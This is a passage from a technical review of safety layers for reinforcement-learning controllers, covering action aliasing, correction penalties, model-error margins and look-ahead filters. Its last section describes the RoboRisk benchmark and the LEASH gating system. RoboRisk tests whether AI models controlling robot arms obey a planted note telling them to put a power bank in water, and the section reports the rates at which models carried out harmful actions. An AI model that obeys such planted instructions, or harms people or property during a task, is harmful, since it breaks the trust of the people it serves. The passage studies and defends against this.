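The safety layer changes proposals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s² to 4 m/s². They all lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. The critic's estimate is flat between 0 and 4, so it doesn't move the policy towards 4. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Training therefore leaves unsafe proposals uncorrected, even those that would be disastrous without the safety layer.

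How much harm this does depends on where the designer puts the layer. If the layer is part of the environment, the learner has access only to its proposal and the outcome. Its critic, an approximation fitted to data, tends to smooth over the flat region, so some slope may remain. If the layer is instead the last stage of the policy, the designer can calculate the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal. In the car example, that derivative is exactly zero for every p below 4, so there is no learning signal in that range. With several controls, the signal is lost only in the corrected direction, so a robot sliding along a wall can still learn how fast to slide but not to stop pushing into the wall.

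Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when the safety layer was inside the policy than when it was outside. With suitable remedies, though, putting the layer inside the policy worked as well as or better than putting it outside on a range of tasks.

Kushwaha and Biron put the safety layer in the environment, where aliasing should be milder, but it still kept four of ten cart-pole runs from learning the task. Total reward in those four runs stayed between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 in the others. In one of the failed runs, the layer mapped 55% of the possible actions to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

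### Charging the policy for corrections

The remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · ((p − e) / Δ)²

Here w is a weight and Δ is half the range of possible actions. The car can brake at 0 to 5 m/s², so Δ is 2.5. With w = 0.3, the penalty is 0.05 for proposing 3 m/s² and 0.77 for proposing 0. The car brakes at 4 m/s² in both cases, but the critic can now learn that proposing 3 is better than proposing 0 and that proposing 4 is better still.

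With this weight, all four stalled runs recovered, reaching rewards of 134 to 137 with no violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. A weight of 1 was too high for one of the four, which recovered only partly. Kushwaha and Biron's comparison of "layer only" and "penalty only" used a different penalty, applied directly to the policy network.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had used the same kind of penalty to discourage reliance on the layer. Like a reward based on the barrier condition, it applies before any limit is broken and is larger for worse proposals. They reason that a perfectly trained policy would never propose an action that needs correcting, since it would be penalized without getting to take that action, but they warn that real training does not guarantee this.

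The cart-pole results support the warning. The SAC policies in the table had trained with the correction penalty, but they were still unsafe in 15% to 30% of cart-pole episodes without the layer. On CartPole stabilization, the layer changed only 1.8% of actions. With so few corrections, the total penalty was very small, which may be why the policy kept proposing actions that needed correction.

Another possible remedy is to train the critic on the action the layer executed, so that it learns the value of braking at 4 m/s² rather than of proposing 0. But the policy is then updated using the critic's estimates for unsafe proposals, which the critic was never trained on. When Kushwaha and Biron tried this, one of ten cart-pole runs stalled even with the correction penalty. In Hamilton and colleagues' 2D docking task, policies trained on corrected actions also did worse once the layer was off.

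*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the layer instead. Like Singletary and colleagues' method, it blends the proposed action with a safe controller's action, whose weight λ rises with the danger. If λ is 0.14, raising the proposed braking by 1 m/s² raises the executed braking by 0.86 m/s², so the policy still learns from the result. This learning signal fades as λ approaches 1, when the machine is in most danger. Blending therefore helps a policy learn caution while the danger is still low, but teaches it little about the last moment before a violation.

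Developers who intend to remove the layer can also train the policy to copy it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) does this for groups of moving agents, training on artificial states close to collision with the layer's corrected actions as targets. Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes without the layer. Among the policies that control acceleration, the only ones that collided in the training scenes were two variants trained without the paper's distillation method.

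### The proof that a permanent layer costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind a perfect safety layer, and run behind the same layer, can earn as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. This supports the case for keeping the layer permanently and counters the common belief that a layer in training limits what a policy can achieve.

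A perfect layer meets two conditions in every state of the largest possible safe set. Every action it executes keeps the system in that set, and it never changes a proposal that would have done so anyway. The argument then has two halves:

1. Whatever a policy proposes behind the layer, the executed actions are safe. A safe policy could have chosen the same actions itself and earned the same reward. So no policy behind the layer can beat the best safe policy.
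2. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, and the layer leaves them alone. It therefore earns its full reward behind the layer too.

The highest reward a policy can earn behind the layer must then equal the highest reward of any safe policy. If training gets within ε of that optimum, the policy and layer together earn within ε of what the best safe policy earns. Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type will converge behind the layer.

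The theorem assumes that a perfect layer exists and does not change over time, that every training episode starts in the safe set, that the dynamics and the reward rule stay fixed, and that rewards are bounded and count for less the later they come. The policy must also keep the same layer after training.

Many barrier-based layers are stricter than a perfect layer. A perfect layer would let the car 12 m from the wall brake at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second, because the car could still stop afterwards, but the barrier condition with α = 1 forbids it. In the discrete version, a layer comes closest to perfect with η = 1 and an h that covers the whole largest safe set. Kushwaha and Biron used η = 0.5 on the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, so the theorem does not rule out some loss of reward there.

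The theorem is also consistent with the stalled runs. It concerns the best reward a policy could reach, and its convergence result applies only to algorithms already guaranteed to converge. The stalled runs show that training a neural network may fail to produce a good policy even when one exists.

More importantly, the theorem places no condition on the proposals. A policy can be optimal behind the layer even if it never proposes braking when the layer's correction is the right action, but the same policy can crash immediately without the layer. The proof therefore shows that a policy can depend on the layer without performing worse while the layer works, but not that such dependence is rare.

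Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheeled robot to reach a goal or circle quickly inside walls. They had to approximate the perfect safety layer with neural networks. A version that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each action had no violations during training across five seeds. A faster version that relied on a learned estimate had some violations, though fewer than the methods without a layer. Both versions matched or exceeded the final reward of ordinary SAC. The policies were always tested with the layer on, so the experiments do not measure how much the policies depend on it.

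### Policies that cooperate with the layer

Adding a layer only after training causes the opposite problem, since the policy has not learned to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. One group of policies trained behind a learned safety layer. Four other groups trained with penalties, budgets or early termination, and Wu and colleagues tested these with and without the same layer added afterwards.

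| Training method | Win rate as trained | Win rate with layer added | Safe episodes as trained | Safe episodes with layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Budget (CPO) | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Budget (Lagrangian) | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

The policies that trained behind the layer won 76.5% of games and were safe in 90.0%. Adding the layer after training made two of the other groups about as safe, but none won nearly as often. Wu and colleagues explain that the policies trained behind the layer learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections, whereas the others kept proposing unsafe actions and lost time to the layer's corrections. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the layer cut the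 early-termination group's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues isolated the same effect in *FAITH* (2026). For a simulated car that must circle within limits, they trained one policy through their learned layer and another without regard to it, then ran both with the layer on. The average reward was 19.20 for the policy trained through the layer and 8.96 for the other, and safety fell slightly, from 100% to 98.4%. A new policy trained through the finished layer earned 18.46, so one layer can serve several policies. Zhang, Singh and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to their method, but note that it guarantees nothing when the layer itself is learned.

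Imitation learning has a version of this problem too. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier-based layer often pushed robot policies trained on demonstrations into states unlike anything in their data, and the policies struggled to recover. A layer that only slowed the robot along its planned path kept it in familiar states, and the robot's task success rate in simulation was 51% higher than with the barrier-based layer.

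These results are good evidence for training with the layer that the machine will use. They are weaker evidence about whether the policy comes to depend on that layer, because neither the game policies nor the car policies ran with their own layer switched off. A policy that avoids corrections should need the layer less, but one that has learned to rely on the layer to brake could win just as many games while the layer is on.

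### How much dependence costs

On the defenders' view, dependence matters only if the layer can fail or someone can remove it. The cost then depends on how often that happens. If the layer is missing in a share f of episodes, the overall risk is

(1 − f) · risk with the layer + f · risk without it

On CartPole stabilization, the SAC policies that Kushwaha and Biron trained with a safety layer had no unsafe episodes with the layer, but 29.5% of episodes were unsafe without it. If the layer were missing in 1% of episodes, about 0.3% of all episodes would be unsafe. Policies trained with a fixed penalty and no layer were unsafe in 6.0% of episodes, so the layer-trained policies would be safer unless the layer was missing in more than a fifth of episodes.

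This calculation assumes the layer is equally likely to be missing in easy and difficult episodes. If the layer tends to fail when the machine is close to a limit, the risk without it could be far above 29.5%, and a policy's own ability to stay safe would matter much more than the average suggests.

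## When the safety layer itself fails

A safety layer can run at every step and still let the machine leave the safe set. Its model may be wrong, no available action may meet the barrier condition, or the limit that the machine exceeds may have no barrier. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a layer needs besides a correct optimisation: up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Much of the evidence on what happens without these comes from Kushwaha and Biron, who documented the failures of their own layer.

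### A margin that covered 3% of the errors

Kushwaha and Biron predict the next value of h with a Koopman model. The model represents the state as a longer list of numbers computed from it, chosen so that the next list is roughly a linear function of the current list and the action. This makes the barrier condition linear in the action too, which keeps the layer's optimisation problem small. Because the prediction is approximate, the margin has to be large enough to cover the error.

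As is usual, they recorded episodes of an existing policy, fitted the model to most of them, and chose a margin that covered 95% of the model's errors on the rest. On new episodes of the same policy, the margin covered 94% to 96% of errors. Coverage was much lower on policies trained by reinforcement learning. The median on 3D quadrotor tracking was 31%, the lowest for any quadrotor policy was 3%, and coverage on HalfCheetah fell as low as 0.2%.

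The cause was too little variation in the data. The recorded policy added random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 to actions whose overall spread was about 0.11, so about 3% of the variance in the actions was independent of the state. When actions and states always vary together, fitting a model to the data cannot separate their effects on what happens next.

Suppose a driver always brakes in proportion to speed, at 5 m/s² when the car is doing 10 m/s and at 4 m/s² when it is doing 8 m/s. The car then loses 5% of its speed every tenth of a second. These data are perfectly predicted both by the true model, in which braking causes the loss, and by a false one, in which the car loses 5% of its speed by itself and the brakes do nothing. A margin measured on these data would therefore be zero for either model. But if a new policy doesn't brake at all at 10 m/s, the false model still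 predicts a loss of 0.5 m/s over the next tenth of a second.

Something similar happened with the 3D quadrotor. The model's estimates of how strongly the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate had the wrong sign, so the model predicted that more thrust from that motor would push the quadrotor down.

Kushwaha and Biron then recorded new data with noise of 0.3. The errors in the motor estimates shrank to between −25% and +12%, and median coverage on the four quadrotor tasks rose to between 88% and 96%. They also tried keeping the bad model and measuring a new margin on a trained policy's own episodes. This restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, and in one case the altitude margin exceeded the largest correction the motors could make in one step. Stronger noise also makes more of the recorded episodes go out of control,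 which is harmless in simulation but may not be on a real machine.

Even with the better data, coverage for one quadrotor policy was only 18%. This matters less than it seems, because a model error breaks the barrier condition only when the action barely satisfies it. For the quadrotor policies trained with SAC behind the layer, that happened on at most 3% of steps, and all 20 policies passed the certification test without a margin.

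The walking and running robots were a harder case. Their policies work close to the speed limit most of the time, and the new data raised median coverage only to 64% on Walker and 53% on HalfCheetah, probably because the model captures the impact of feet on the ground poorly. Kushwaha and Biron therefore adjusted the margin ρ after every training step:

ρ ← ρ + γ(0.95 − c)

Here γ is a small step size, and c is 1 if the margin covered the latest error and 0 otherwise. Each covered error shrinks the margin by 0.05γ and each missed error enlarges it by 0.95γ, so the changes cancel out when the margin covers 95% of errors. Without this adjustment, Walker exceeded its speed limit on 31.9% of steps instead of 2.4%, and HalfCheetah on 72.3% instead of 0.0%.

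*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) measures model error by the barrier loss, which is the error's effect on the barrier condition. The true condition holds whenever this loss is no larger than the margin. The paper certifies margins with e-values, a form of statistical evidence that remains valid even if the evaluator checks it after every new observation.

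### A machine that no longer matches the model

Kushwaha and Biron also changed the quadrotor after training. The table gives the percentage of episodes that broke a protected limit.

| Change and task | SAC | SAC-Penalty | SAC-Lagrangian | KCBF-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% heavier, 3D stabilization | 100 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% heavier, 3D tracking | 100 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% lighter, 3D stabilization | 61 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
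| 5% lighter, 3D tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant downward force, 3D stabilization | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant downward force, 3D tracking | 69 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The safety layer handled a downward force equal to 3% of the quadrotor's weight, but when the quadrotor was 5% heavier, it sank below its minimum altitude in every episode. Its thrust could vary by only 10% above or below the amount needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the available upward correction.

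Kushwaha and Biron tested whether the learned model caused the failures by replacing it with the simulator's own physical model, whose prediction errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier quadrotor still failed in every 3D episode because the new model also used the original weight. The more accurate model clearly helped only with the lighter quadrotor on stabilization, where unsafe episodes fell from 26% to 4%.

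A larger margin helped. In the certification under a random mixture of such changes, most of the margins that passed on the 3D tasks were two to eight times the original. With these margins, at most 16% of the heavier quadrotor's episodes were unsafe, down from all of them. Average reward on the 3D tasks also rose from 184 to 188, because fewer episodes failed.

A change in the machine doesn't always make the safety layer fail. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) lowered the friction under a machine avoiding obstacles at 4 m/s, without changing any of its models. The planner alone was unsafe on 3 of 16 obstacle layouts with friction at 85% of its original value, and on 7 with friction at 70%. With the layer, the machine was unsafe on none at 85% and 1 at 70%, and it also reached its goal more often. With only 16 layouts, even the larger difference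 (7 versus 1) could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### When one step is not enough

At each step, the layer can change h only as much as the machine's actuators allow before the next step. Kushwaha and Biron calculate this actuation authority before training, measuring it from the middle of the action range, and divide it by the margin. For the braking car, each extra 1 m/s² of braking raises dh/dt by 2 m/s, and half the braking range is 2.5 m/s², so the authority is 5 m/s. With a margin of 1 m/s, the ratio is 5. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning.

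The safety layer can fail when the robot has too little control authority, as in the narrow-corridor task, Point Run 0. The robot can push forwards or backwards and turn, but it cannot move sideways. If it drifts towards a wall while facing along the corridor, it has to turn before it can push itself away. The layer checks only one step, so it cannot plan the turn and the push together.

The layer could not enforce every barrier condition on 10.6% of steps. The SAC policies with the layer were unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for policies trained with a budget and no layer. A larger margin could not help, because it required more from actions that were already too weak. None of the five policies passed certification, even with eight times the original margin.

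Even so, SAC was far less safe without the layer. PPO policies trained behind the same layer were unsafe in 10% of episodes, and three of the five passed, more than with any other method. The PPO policies failed to meet a barrier condition on 1.5% of steps, so they seem to have learned to avoid states the layer could not handle. They earned less reward, however (701 against 838).

The authority ratio was 0.91 on this task and 1.38 on the task of circling inside a square, where the layer never failed. The check would therefore have flagged both tasks. It ranked them correctly, but two tasks are too few to show where the threshold should be.

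### States in which the action does not affect h

An action can also have no immediate effect on h at all. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, demonstrated this with a small real quadrotor that could move only up and down. Its safe set was an ellipse around a height of 1.125 m:

h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4v²

Here z is the height and v the vertical speed. If the motors produce a vertical acceleration a, then

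dh/dt = −2.62(z − 1.125)v − 8va

When the quadrotor is momentarily still, v is zero and so are both terms. The barrier condition then holds for every acceleration, so the layer allows whatever the policy proposes. A layer that reacted continuously would start correcting as soon as v changed, but a computer holds the same command until the next step, by which time the quadrotor may already be moving too fast.

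Brunke and colleagues gave a quadrotor a policy that always commanded slightly too little thrust to hover. In some states, the safety layer switched rapidly between passing the policy's command through unchanged and correcting it. The thrust swung between 14% below and 37% above the level needed to hover, and the quadrotor left its safe set.

Three remedies were tested on the same quadrotor. One makes the layer favour a fallback controller as the action's effect on h approaches zero, which greatly reduced the swings and kept the quadrotor in the safe set. Another rotates the ellipse so that the quadrotor passes through the inactive states only where the policy's command is harmless. The third replaces the ellipse with a smaller set bounded by straight lines, each chosen so that thrust always affects the corresponding barrier. The quadrotor briefly left this smaller set but stayed inside the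 original one. The fallback remedy takes little computation, and it suits complex machines best because the designer doesn't have to find all the inactive states in advance.

### Overriding a sound manoeuvre

Sometimes the layer chooses an action that meets the condition, but the result is no safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) found this in a simulation of delivery drones. About 65 drones flew crossing and merging routes in each episode, and every second each drone's policy chose to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones closer than 100 m counted as a near mid-air collision.

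The policy had trained with accurate positions. In the test, an adversary distorted the positions in the satellite navigation data by up to 60 m in each direction and the velocities by up to 2 m/s, always making the traffic look safer than it was. Zongo and Wei calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the distorted data and used it in two ways. An ordinary safety layer checked the policy's action against the barrier condition in that situation. Observation filtering instead gave the policy that situation as its input and executed whatever action the policy chose.

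The safety layer made no measurable difference. Observation filtering cut near mid-air collisions from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02 and raised the average minimum separation from 250 m to 375 m.

An action that met the barrier condition was almost always available, so the failures did not come from a lack of control authority. Zongo and Wei attribute them to the safety layer's short time horizon. The policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds, but the barrier condition covers only the next second. For example, a drone might speed up to clear a crossing before another drone arrives. Speeding up brings the two together faster at first, so the layer may slow the drone down, and both then reach the crossing at about the same time.

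The choice of h made this worse. For two drones a distance d apart and closing head-on at speed c, it was

h = d² − 100² − α·d·c

where α now sets how strongly closing speed counts. At their usual cruising speed, two such drones approach each other at 40 m/s. With α = 5 seconds, h becomes negative when they are 241 m apart, but with α = 20 seconds it is already negative at 812 m. The layer then interferes in many harmless encounters, and with α = 20 the drones did worse than with no layer.

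The explanation is plausible, but Zongo and Wei did not trace individual manoeuvres that the layer had spoiled. Their layer also assumed that the other drone would hold its speed for the next second, although that drone was also choosing its own action. They note that they wrote the barrier by hand, added the layer after training and allowed only three actions, so a layer trained together with the policy might do better.

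With accurate navigation data, observation filtering raised near mid-air collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. It also provides no safety guarantee by itself, because it depends entirely on the policy responding well to the altered input.

### Layers that look further ahead

Some layers from 2026 address this short view directly. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* keeps the barrier condition as a strict requirement and adds a neural network W, which estimates the total of all future squared corrections from a given state. The layer then prefers actions for which

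W(next state) − W(current state) + (current correction)² ≤ 0

A correction is worthwhile if it reduces expected later corrections by at least its own size. The layer may break this second rule, with a penalty, but it may never break the barrier condition, so a badly trained W can make the layer inefficient but not unsafe.

In one test flight around two obstacles, the first proposed action met the barrier condition, so a conventional layer left it unchanged. This raised W, the estimate of future corrections, by 2.04. The new layer made a correction that immediately added 0.72 to the total and lowered W by 0.70. Over the whole flight, total corrections fell from 218 with the conventional layer to 94 with the new one, and the smallest clearance grew from 6 cm to 22 cm. The new layer took an average of 3.3 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.3 for the conventional layer and 25 for a layer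 that optimised 15 steps at once.

This layer has a solution exactly when the conventional layer has one, so it does not solve the corridor problem by itself. It cannot help a robot in a state where no action meets the condition.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) replaces the one-step rule with a search over longer action sequences. The safety layer predicts the state after the proposed action, then simulates many random sequences of later actions from there. If at least one sequence stays safe and ends in a state the machine can hold, such as standing still, the layer executes the proposal and stores that sequence as a backup. Otherwise it follows the backup from the previous step. A robot that needs to turn before it pushes can therefore proceed if one of the samples contains that manoeuvre.

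They also bound how often the layer intervenes needlessly. With

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

samples, an intervention means, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a share ε of the sequences the layer might have drawn were safe. For ε = 10% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 757 samples. The simpler formula for failure-free tests, (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, would need only 350. Either way, the bound depends on how the layer draws its samples. If it almost never draws the one manoeuvre that works, it will intervene even though a safe way out exists.

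Park and colleagues tested the safety layer on a learned policy that controlled all the vehicles at a simulated intersection. The policy alone caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 cases with three, four and five vehicles respectively, and adding the layer prevented them all. The layer intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases, so with five vehicles, at least 23 of those 38 would have ended safely without it. The layer's model of the vehicles was exact, so these tests do not show how well the layer would work with an inaccurate model.

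Training the controller with the layer can also reduce the harm a one-step layer does. Chen and colleagues simulated a controller with a layer and one round obstacle. From a region of starting points, the system stopped against the obstacle and never reached its target. After they trained the controller with the layer, the system reached the target from every starting point they tested.

### Limits without a barrier

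A safety layer enforces only the limits encoded as barriers, so the 3D tracking quadrotor that Kushwaha and Biron trained with their layer still broke other limits on 12.6% of steps.

Adding barriers only partly solved the problem. With barriers for two of the tilt and rotation angles, the share of steps with a violation fell to 8.1%, but the reward also fell, from 213 to 200. A barrier for forward speed failed to keep the quadrotor within its speed limit, even though the barrier's model allowed the action's effect to vary with the quadrotor's state. With that barrier added, the quadrotor broke a protected limit in 21% of episodes.

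Training with a Lagrange multiplier on all the limits, with the original safety layer in place, reduced the violating steps to 0.0% at a reward of 204. Policies trained with the multiplier and no layer did equally well on this task, so the layer added nothing under normal conditions. The layer did help on the two cart-pole tasks, where the multiplier alone left some episodes unsafe and the combination left none. For limits without a barrier, however, the multiplier controls only the average number of violations.

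### The price in performance

The Walker policies lost the most reward under certified safety, keeping about an eighth of their average (318 out of 2,546). On HalfCheetah, the reward fell from 2,710 to 1,878. Kushwaha and Biron explain that the certified policies are safe largely because they move slowly.

The layer was not worth using on these two robots. Walker policies trained with a fixed penalty and no layer earned a reward of 2,697 and exceeded the speed limit on 0.0% of steps. Eight of the ten penalty-trained policies for the two robots passed the certification test as they were.

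On the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, by contrast, certification barely reduced the SAC policies' reward. *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (2026) found a similarly small loss in performance for learned policies that had to observe a target up close without entering a keep-out zone around it. A barrier-based layer cut violations from 33% to none in 2,000 episodes, and the satellite still covered 99.2% of the target on average. The loss therefore seems to depend mainly on whether good performance requires working at the limit.

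### Harm that no barrier function describes

A robot arm can ruin a phone by putting it into a bowl of water while satisfying every barrier condition, because it hits nothing and stays within its speed limits. A designer could write a barrier that keeps this phone away from this bowl, but could not write one for every object that must stay dry. The problem has become more pressing because general AI models can now control robot arms directly. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RoboRisk to measure such harm.

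RoboRisk has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In some, the request is harmful, such as putting a phone in water. In others, the request is fine but the direct route is dangerous, or a hand or a pet appears in the target container halfway through. The remaining tasks test whether the model obeys a planted note, such as one telling it to put a power bank in water, and whether it remembers an allergy the user mentioned earlier. Human reviewers judged every run. They included likely harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a cup of milk over a power strip counts even if nothing spills.

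Zhu and colleagues also propose LEASH, a protective system with three gates. A task gate checks the user's request, an action gate checks each proposed movement, and a commit gate runs just before the gripper opens or the arm pours. At each gate, a fast AI model called Jev uses the current camera images to produce a safety score between 0 and 1, and LEASH blocks the proposal if the score is too low. The controlling model and all three gates receive the same 13 written safety rules.

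| Controlling model | Harmful runs in simulation, alone | In simulation, with LEASH | On the real arm, alone | On the real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0.00% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
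| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

LEASH reduced harm for every model and raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful. Each entry in the simulated results is based on 276 runs, but the real-arm results are based on one run per task, so even a model with no harmful runs on the real arm could still be harmful fairly often.

Like a safety layer, LEASH checks proposals before the robot acts on them. But its checks are learned, and no proof guarantees that a high score means a safe outcome. *Physical AI* says that learned permission checks need evidence of their calibration, coverage and timing. Zhu and colleagues report some of this evidence. Jev's task gate judged 81% of simulated requests correctly but blocked only about half of the harmful ones. Of the movements that the other two gates approved for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, more than 99.9% were safe. Nobody knows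 how many of the blocked movements would have been safe, because the robot never carried them out.

The high approval figure also reflects the controlling models as much as the gates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused all the harmful requests that the task gate had let through, and they rarely proposed a harmful movement. With the weaker GPT-6 Luna in control, 25 to 33 unsafe movements passed the action gate. A barrier-based layer protects the machine whatever the policy proposes, provided its assumptions hold, whereas LEASH protects it least when the controlling model is most likely to propose unsafe movements.

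It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gates. The models running alone did not receive the written rules, and the cost kept Zhu and colleagues from testing the rules without the gates.

Barriers can express some of the remaining harm. Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and hit the camera on the arm's wrist, and GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with people in simulation. A gate call takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, which is too slow to check motor commands many times a second, but a barrier-based layer can check each command in well under a millisecond. A robot of this kind could use a barrier-based layer to limit how the arm moves and learned gates to judge what the robot is about to do.
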